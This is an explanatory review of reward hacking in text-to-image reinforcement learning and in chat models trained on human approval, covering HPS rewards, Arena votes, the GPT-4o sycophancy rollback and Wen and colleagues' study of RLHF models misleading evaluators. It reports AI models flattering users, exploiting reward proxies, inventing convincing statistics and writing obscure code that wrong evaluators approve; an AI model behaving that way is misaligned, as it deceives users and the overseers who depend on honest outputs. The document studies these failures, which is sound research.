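| Training reward | Prompt requirements met | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
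|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30% | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77% | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62% | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward | 64.32% | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46% | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Switching from scores to win rates reduced the dark style but accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on the prompts. The rest came with the pairwise model. Randomly flipping 10% of that model's decisions lowered the result only to 67.92%. But random flips, like the reversed labels in Coste and colleagues' tests, do not represent a shared bias.

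The explanation also has a gap. The problem is that normalisation gives the advantages in every group the same overall spread, so groups with nearly equal scores affect training as much as groups with widely different scores, but no more. Win rates have the same problem, because an image wins a comparison whether it leads by 0.001 or 0.1. Wang and colleagues point out that win rates vary more within a group, but their method then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the wider spread.

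Win rates remove the extra advantage an image gets for an extreme score. With ordinary scores, an image far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65. With win rates, the best of eight clearly ranked images always gets 1.53, however far ahead it is. This limit on the advantage may matter more than the size of the gaps, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

The quality scores are weak evidence that the remedy works. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score were all higher for the generator trained on HPSv2 than for the untrained one, even though the trained generator's images were visibly over-saturated. If these scores do not reflect that fault, high scores for the win-rate version do not prove that its images look better. Nobody compared the generators' images for quality. Human judgements were used only to check Gemini, which agreed with the majority of five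 annotators on 83% of 400 judgements about whether an image met a stated requirement.

### Which rewards produced which artefacts

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reward on Janus-Pro, an image generator that works piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

| Training reward | What it measures | What the images looked like |
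|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | People's preferences | Vivid, over-saturated colours and less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether a detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a vision-language model thinks the image fits the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

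HPSv2 produced over-saturation in both FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro, two very different generators, so the fault probably lies in the score.

Every reward also led to broken structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which human annotators judged that one image had such artefacts and the other did not. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in only 53% of pairs, and an aesthetic score did so in 42%. ImageReward was the best existing score at 68%, counting ties as half. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. This is unsurprising for a detector, since a warped racket is still recognisable as a racket.

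Their fix, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is

probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no").

Hong and colleagues left the model unchanged and used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question. A program collected the model's mistakes, used a language model to generate better wordings, and kept those that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberately surreal elements. With this question, the model identified the clean image in 80% of the pairs. This figure may overstate its accuracy, because the paper describes only one small labelled collection and does not clearly separate the examples used for tuning from those used for testing.

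They then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of images from the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Fits the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
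| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Training on HPSv2 alone raised the images' aesthetic rating from GPT-4o but made them less realistic. ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism but somewhat lowered the aesthetic rating. Results on two other automatic benchmarks were mostly consistent with these findings, but Hong and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained generators. ArtifactReward is also a fixed proxy, so longer training could produce artefacts that its question does not cover.

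### Newer and larger sets of human choices

The older scores were trained mostly on images from early generators, so better data is one possible remedy. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added images from newer generators and about 58,000 good photographs, which give the reward model examples of images better than any generator's. Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair of images, and training used only the pairs on which almost all of them agreed. HPSv3 also predicts a range for each score instead of a single number, so doubtful labels have less influence.

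The gain in accuracy required both the new data and a larger network. HPSv3 reached 76.9% on the new test set. The same network trained on any of the three older datasets reached at most 66.6%, and CLIP trained on the new data reached 63.5%.

Ma and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, on each score for 300 steps. From their own inspection of sample images, they report less reward hacking with HPSv3 than with HPSv2, which led the generator to add meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light.

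*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a further update. It argues that HPSv3 learned mainly from pairs of images that came from different generators and often differed greatly in quality, whereas reinforcement learning compares similar images from the same generator. The team therefore used Qwen-Image, a more capable generator, to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for following the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included correct anatomy and plausible physics.

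This yielded 212,000 choices after filtering. The filter dropped a human choice if both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with it, which removed about a third of the choices on prompt-following and 29% of those on aesthetic quality. Some of the removed choices were no doubt mistakes. But if people had rejected images with a fault and both models had overrated those images, the filter would have deleted the judgements needed to correct the models' error.

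The second stage of training used unlabelled images from several generators and from different points in reinforcement learning. It trained HPSv3++ to account for the generator's ability and the training step, and to spread its scores more widely as reinforcement learning goes on. More widely spread scores are not necessarily more accurate. GRPO's normalisation cancels the change if all the gaps between scores grow by the same factor, so the wider spread can help only if it also changes the order of the images or the relative size of the gaps.

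HPSv3++ predicted people's choices better than HPSv3 on newer images (86.7% against 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set), but slightly worse on the older ImageReward and PickScore test sets. The table shows the results when its designers trained FLUX.1-dev on each score. GenEval automatically checks whether an image contains the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Training step | GenEval, trained on HPSv3 | HPSv2 score of those images | GenEval, trained on HPSv3++ |
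|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.277 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.878 | 0.291 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.302 | 0.887 |
| 300 | 0.880 | 0.314 | 0.904 |
| 400 | 0.870 | 0.324 | 0.908 |
| 500 | 0.825 | 0.329 | 0.903 |

When the generator was trained on HPSv3, its GenEval score peaked at step 200 and fell below its starting value by step 500, while its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose throughout. With HPSv3++, GenEval peaked later and barely declined, but CLIPScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.271 to 0.246, a larger drop than with HPSv3. On Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator, 500 training steps lowered GenEval from 0.869 to 0.803 with HPSv3 and to 0.831 with HPSv3++.

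These runs used no KL penalty. The HPSv3++ paper acknowledges that both scores are more prone to reward hacking under aggressive settings, and that images from generators trained on the two scores differ less obviously under conservative ones.

### What human judges preferred

Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to guide a search that involves no training, and had people judge the results. The search first uses the score to choose the best of four generators for a prompt. That generator makes a batch of images, and the search uses the score to select one. The generator then mixes that image with noise and starts the next batch from it. Across 100 prompts, people preferred the HPSv3 results to those from ImageReward 87% of the time. HPSv3 also beat HPSv2 and PickScore. In the researchers' own examples, searching with PickScore led to over-saturated colours.

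In a human test of HPSv3++, 12 annotators compared images for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image, one trained on HPSv3++ and the other on HPSv3 with otherwise identical settings. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that newer human data make a better training target. However, the annotators did not see images from the untrained generator, so the test doesn't show whether either version had improved. Both versions were also trained with the aggressive settings, under which HPSv3 may have failed unusually badly.

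### Five million public votes

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, runs a website where the public sees two images for the same prompt and votes for one without knowing which models made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), who work for Arena, trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes. The votes cover more than 100 generators and run from April 2025 to June 2026. During training, the team randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, so that the reward model would depend less on such features. E-LPIPS used random changes in a similar way.

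Over-optimisation still occurred despite the large, recent dataset. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The same happened with PickScore. Ban and colleagues think that votes capture general appeal but contain little information about less common requirements, such as including every object in a long prompt.

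They therefore added three kinds of checks, all carried out by a vision-language model:

- A *faithfulness* checklist asks whether the image contains what the prompt requested. It has about 18 questions per prompt.
- A *constraint* checklist asks whether the image avoids unwanted additions. It applies only to prompts that call for strict adherence, because adding a figure to a loosely described landscape can be a legitimate choice.
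- *Hack detectors* look for specific faults that had appeared in earlier training. One looks for garbled text that nobody requested. Another compares the image with one from the untrained generator, to catch a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon.

The first two checks add to the reward, but the hack detectors can only lower it. The preference score is normalised so that an average image gets 0. If a detector finds a fault, a positive preference score drops to 0, while a negative one is unchanged. For example, garbled text reduces a score of 1.2 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 as it is. Images without faults get no bonus, because that would give the generator another score to exploit.

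The detectors find only faults that someone has already noticed and described. They use Qwen3.6-27B, the same vision-language model from which Ban and colleagues built the preference reward. The detectors and the reward may therefore miss some of the same faults, as related translation metrics do.

Ban and colleagues tested the finished generators on Arena's public leaderboard, where people judge the images. Training raised FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating from 1133 to 1202, which means voters would prefer the trained version to the untrained one about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose from 1204 to 1224, with a margin of ±13 on the new rating, which means voters would prefer the trained version about 53% of the time. The untrained generators were on the same leaderboard, so the full method clearly made FLUX.2-dev more popular with voters.

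The leaderboard tests the complete method, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Its voters also come from the same website as those whose votes were used in training, so the test would miss any bias the two groups of voters share. The same problem applies to chat models trained on public votes.

### Loss of diversity

Preference training also tends to make a generator's images more alike. *HPSv3++* reports this effect as reinforcement learning progressed, with the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group falling from 1.07 to 0.82. The cartoons that turned photorealistic in Ban and colleagues' experiment are a related loss, since a popular style replaced the one the user had asked for.

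This can happen even if the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw a prompt in style A, B or C, and the styles have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Only 55% of people would choose A over C. The ideal model under a KL penalty then draws each style with probability proportional to e^(score/β), by the formula behind DPO.

| Penalty weight β | Style A | Style B | Style C |
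|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| 0.05 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With a weak penalty, nearly every user gets style A, including the 45% who would have preferred C to A. This happens even without an error in the reward model because, apart from the penalty, the training target counts only the average score of single images and gives no value to variety.

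The quality measures in *Pref-GRPO* and *HPSv3++* also score one image at a time, so they would not reveal a loss of variety. A measure that can is the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. It passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and compares the average and spread of the network's responses. For a single response, the distance is

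(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If the averages match but the standard deviation is 1 for the real images and 0.2 for the generated ones, the distance is 0.64, however attractive each image is. Inception learned to recognise objects, not to judge quality, so this distance is also a proxy, and a low value does not guarantee that people will like the images.

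## Chat models trained on people's own approval

When an image generator over-optimises a reward model, the cause may be that the reward model predicted people's choices badly. That explanation is weaker for chat models, because their developers can train on users' approval and then test the finished model on real users. Training usually still needs a model that predicts approval, but in the two main cases below, people also approved of the trained model's answers, many of which were flattering or wrong.

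### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please its users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in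 check. It also believes the clicks probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In an invented example, suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new rewards each give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new reward is added, with 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If both are added, with 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

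OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of test prompts. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its launch process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

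By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up on reassuring advice has usually not acted on it yet, so the click cannot show whether the advice was good. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between several personalities. In its second account it also promised to test for sycophancy, add an optional trial phase before some launches, and take its expert testers more seriously. It said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

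OpenAI published no measurements with either account and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. The case is better evidence about testing than about training, because real users' approval in testing helped persuade OpenAI to release a model that it withdrew within days.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

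*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used controlled experiments to compare people's approval with known right answers on two tasks.

- In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. Several people without a time limit had already established the right answer.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, about 34 on average.

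The researchers trained language models with 7 billion parameters by PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the text version of Arena's blind image comparisons. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and true correctness.

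People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who had used the language before had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
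|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed. The last column gives the false-positive rate only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain its rise. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

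If correctness stayed exactly level, the figures imply that almost all the extra mistakes evaluators made on programs came from approving wrong ones. In the first reading setting, about a third came from rejecting correct answers, so training had made correct answers harder to recognise as well as wrong answers harder to catch.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and then the other. Afterwards, it invented convincing statistics and kept its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate parts, so evaluators had to rely on their own three to five tests instead of reading the code. Some wrong programs passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's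 passed 58.3%, but the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning therefore did not produce misleading answers by itself, and the choice of what to reward mattered.

### A challenge to the experiment

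In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The model being trained was given only the first 480 or so tokens of each passage, out of an average of 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could not check the answer against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

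They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A further test shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. The model now learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the older model or the lack of reasoning also contributed.

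The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation, and they repeated only one of the two reading settings.

Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because hurried people cannot check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions it, and it makes the experiment less typical of ordinary training. The human results still show that people can approve more wrong answers after this kind of training, but they are a poor guide to how much this happens when the model and its judge can both see the evidence.

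### What voters reward besides quality

Evaluators' mistakes are easier to exploit if they follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were confident, agreeable or long. Researchers can estimate some of these effects from the very large number of votes on Chatbot Arena.

Arena normally ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the formula. With length alone, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

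1/(1 + e^−(a − b + γz)),

where a and b are the models' strengths, z is the difference in length divided by the total length of the two answers, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

If γ is 1 and two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 200 tokens, z is 0.5 and the longer answer wins 62% of the time. That lead would count as model strength in the ordinary ranking, but the adjusted ranking counts it as an effect of length.

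Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place.

By the following April, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, so *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for tone and emojis. A language model classified the tone of each answer. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time. After adjustment, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Some of the 64% may therefore reflect cheerful answers being longer or coming from better models. Emojis had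 almost no effect.

Both analyses are observational, as their designers acknowledge. A step-by-step explanation is longer and may also be better, so the adjustment could remove some quality along with the padding. Randomised trials that changed only the length or tone would separate quality from padding.

Even so, such adjustments have become common. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-adjusted ranking as the site's default view in October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

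### Competing for public votes

A high rank on Chatbot Arena is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for its voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only one. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-n sampling, except that developers select among whole models instead of answers and use public votes instead of a reward model.

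Part of the gain from such a search is due to chance. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between. Each score had a margin of about ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error of each score is about 11 points. Picking the higher score from two identical models would then add about 6 points on average, and picking the highest from 27 identical models would add about 22.

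Real differences between versions add to this. Two versions of a larger model, both good candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. Choosing the higher-scoring one may bring a real improvement, but only in whatever voters reward.

Arena disputes the size of the effect. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises the score by about 11 points, and says the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release. Its criticism of the paper's simulation is fair, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, and the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Arena also denies favouring large companies, saying any developer may test several versions if there is capacity. It agreed that if a model was chosen from more than ten private versions tested in parallel,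 its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Collecting fresh votes on a model removes the luck from its score, but not the effect of tuning it to voters' tastes. In its first response, Arena pointed out that it publishes only the score of the released model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that developers can still test dozens of versions and keep the most popular.

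Llama 4 Maverick shows the possible gap. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an experimental chat version of the model, and Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (both quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked only 32nd on 12 April 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). The experimental version also lost places when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. Its high rank did not apply to the version that most people could download, though none of this proves that customising made the model less useful.

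Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer can gain by training on data from the site. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each version to Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and how many questions each version answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

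| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objects that the experiment used no human votes. ArenaHard scores normally have a 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking, but that figure comes from ordinary models and may not hold for models trained on the site's data. Some of the gain may also be ordinary overfitting, because 7.3% of the prompts from one month reappeared word for word in the next. MMLU tests only one kind of ability, so the experiment shows that the gain did not carry over to knowledge questions, but it does not show a general decline.

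Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which submits models to the site, and Arena was defending its own product.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work on AI, argues more broadly that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how models perform in long and consequential tasks. The style analyses support part of this, but large differences between models remain after adjusting for style. Votes on a brief exchange probably reflect both the quality of the answers and a preference for length and charm.

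### Hurried judgement as a proxy

These cases can be interpreted in two ways. One is that quick approval is itself a proxy for the judgement the same person would reach after checking an answer or living with its consequences. Optimising for approval would then make it a worse guide to that judgement, as happens with any other proxy. The other is that people's judgement is sound but developers collect it badly, in which case more time, expertise or information would solve the problem.

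Collecting more votes from hurried judges would not correct their errors. Suppose 60% of them prefer a flattering answer that most would reject after checking. That answer would win a majority 68% of the time with five votes, and 98% of the time with 101.

More effort did not help much in Wen and colleagues' experiment either. Their programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests, yet made more mistakes. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. But all of them worked under a tight time limit. The readers had three minutes, while a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

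OpenAI's expert testers spent much longer with the model than users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of the testers sensed a problem that the A/B test did not show. They could not say what was wrong, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to these doubts, even though the testers' judgement was better.

The strongest support for the second reading comes from experiments that supplied better information. Training on the full set of tests, instead of the two simplest, made programs more correct and less misleading. In Chandna and colleagues' version of the reading task, training with the full passage raised accuracy by 23 points, whereas training with the shortened passage taught the model little. Both the reward model and the model being trained received the full passage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a better-informed judge.

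Wen and colleagues had less success with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is wrong. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, a probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. On the model trained with PPO, a probe did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues also listed ways for language models to help human judges, such as writing critiques, generating tests or debating each other, but noted in 2024 that most trials of these methods had not used the kind of subtle, misleading errors that training on approval seems to produce.

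The two readings are compatible where an answer can be checked. Hurried approval is a proxy, and giving the judge the passage or the full tests brings that approval closer to the goal. Style adjustments similarly improve rankings, but they correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. The first version of Arena's adjustment left out tone, and its analysts added it after models had become more expressive.

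Better information is harder to supply for personal advice, which OpenAI says people now seek from ChatGPT much more than a year before the update. No passage or set of tests contains the right answer, and the results of the advice may take months to appear. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI plans to measure, is a better proxy than a click because it would reflect advice that users come to regret. It would still miss advice that harmed them without their realising it.
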